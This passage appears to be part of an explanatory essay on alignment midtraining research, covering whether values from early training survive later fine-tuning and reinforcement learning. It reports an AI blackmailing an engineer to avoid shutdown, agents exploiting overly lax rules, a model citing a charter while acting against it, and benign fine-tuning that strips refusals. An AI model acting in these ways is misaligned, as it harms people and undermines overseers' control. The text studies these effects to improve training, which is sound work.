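| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had been trained on the bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training.

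The effect of the early material also lasted through training on unrelated work. Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the models' rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. But when the models were trained on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four began giving harmful answers on other subjects too, and the good examples did not consistently protect against this.

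This is evidence against the commenter's prediction, at least where later training doesn't oppose the value. The evidence is limited because the test questions offered only two options, the post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks, and each model came from a single training run.

Behaviour learned early in training may also last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was much more robust. Early material can also affect what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical fine-tuning could still end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

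### Adding reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test that adds the missing reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers took a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model and trained copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples. The copies then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks from reward, without any safety training.

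On questions like those in the documents, the copy with good examples still did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, though the gaps were small. The pattern largely disappeared on other tests. In most of the conversation tests, the two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a copy that had read neither set. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading either set may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

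Anthropic had better results with different documents and a different kind of reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. One of their tests puts the model in a fictional company where it can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

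Kutasov and colleagues then gave several versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning. The versions previously trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. However, this further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged that.

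Reinforcement learning can also instill lasting values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted when people tried to undermine them. Whether later training erases a value therefore depends more on what that training rewards than on how much of it there is.

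### When a few examples point the other way

In a sharper test, the later training directly opposes the built-in value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then gave it 8,192 examples of the task.

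When following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew meant the same choice in every training example, the model later followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two differed. When the experimenters replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse test, a model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 examples in favour of the charter cut this to 46%.

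The opposing examples also weakened the charter's influence enough that price began to affect the model's choices. Before training on them, the model followed the charter at about the same rate however much more the charter's crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less often as the price difference grew.

Conversation alone would not have revealed this, because both versions described and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a smaller model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.

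A value can also fade because later examples leave it out. Baines and colleagues taught models eight rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. The models followed the other four rules less often as fine-tuning went on. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, and developers may have better unpublished methods. But the effect of the 2% appeared in models of several sizes and with different amounts of early material.

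#### Harmless training that removes refusals

Later training can weaken a value even when none of the examples oppose it. Developers usually train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless examples undid much of this training. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

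The models could still detect dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues read the signals in successive layers and found that the signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying now overrode it in the last layers. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without any training.

This is encouraging for repair, but only if someone notices the damage. Techniques that limited changes to the network helped after a little extra training, but less after a lot. Tice and colleagues' models, by contrast, withstood 728 million tokens of unrelated training, which fits the idea that early values last longer. But one experiment counted answers to harmful requests and the other counted choices between two written options, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

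### Values that data can revise, and values that it can't

From a Bayesian point of view, it is less surprising that 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they are not evidence for either. The 164 all fit the profit motive better, and even if each were only 10% more likely under it, together they would multiply its odds by about 6 million.

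Any prior that data can revise loses influence as the data grows. In the Bayesian formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use, a network's error counts once for every example, but its prior counts only once. A designer can delay this loss with a stronger prior, or prevent it by ruling out some networks or actions altogether.

Ruling things out is a mistake when the prior is wrong. Balogh tested this with a supervisor whose rules were too cautious in one place and too lax in another. An agent with a frozen measure inherited both faults, while one whose measure kept learning from what happened to people corrected both. When the measure also learned from the agent's own reward, the agent corrected the excessive caution but, in four of five runs, exploited the place where the rules were too lax.

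This suggests choosing what kind of data may revise a value, instead of allowing all data or none. Balogh calculates how much outside influence the measure can absorb. Suppose a fraction f of its training labels come from a source that calls everything fine, with a grade of 1. The measure's value for a missed deadline then approaches

0.2(1 − f) + f

and reaches the veto's threshold of 1/2 when f is 3/8. Below that, the measure shifts but the agent's decisions stay the same. The calculation assumes that people know which labels come from which source, which is hard to arrange for a language model trained on text from the whole internet.

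Even with this compromise, data can correct the agent's view of which actions cause harm, but not the list of what counts as harm. Balogh's strictest version also freezes the measure after checking it, and Balogh notes that such a gate "preserves a wrong table as faithfully as a right one". It remains an open question whether a single learning rule could both repair mistakes and guarantee good behaviour without an outside check.

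The delivery robot's designer would face the same choice. If the list of harms includes only collisions, someone has to be able to add others later, such as frightening people, in a way that the robot's own rewards can't influence.
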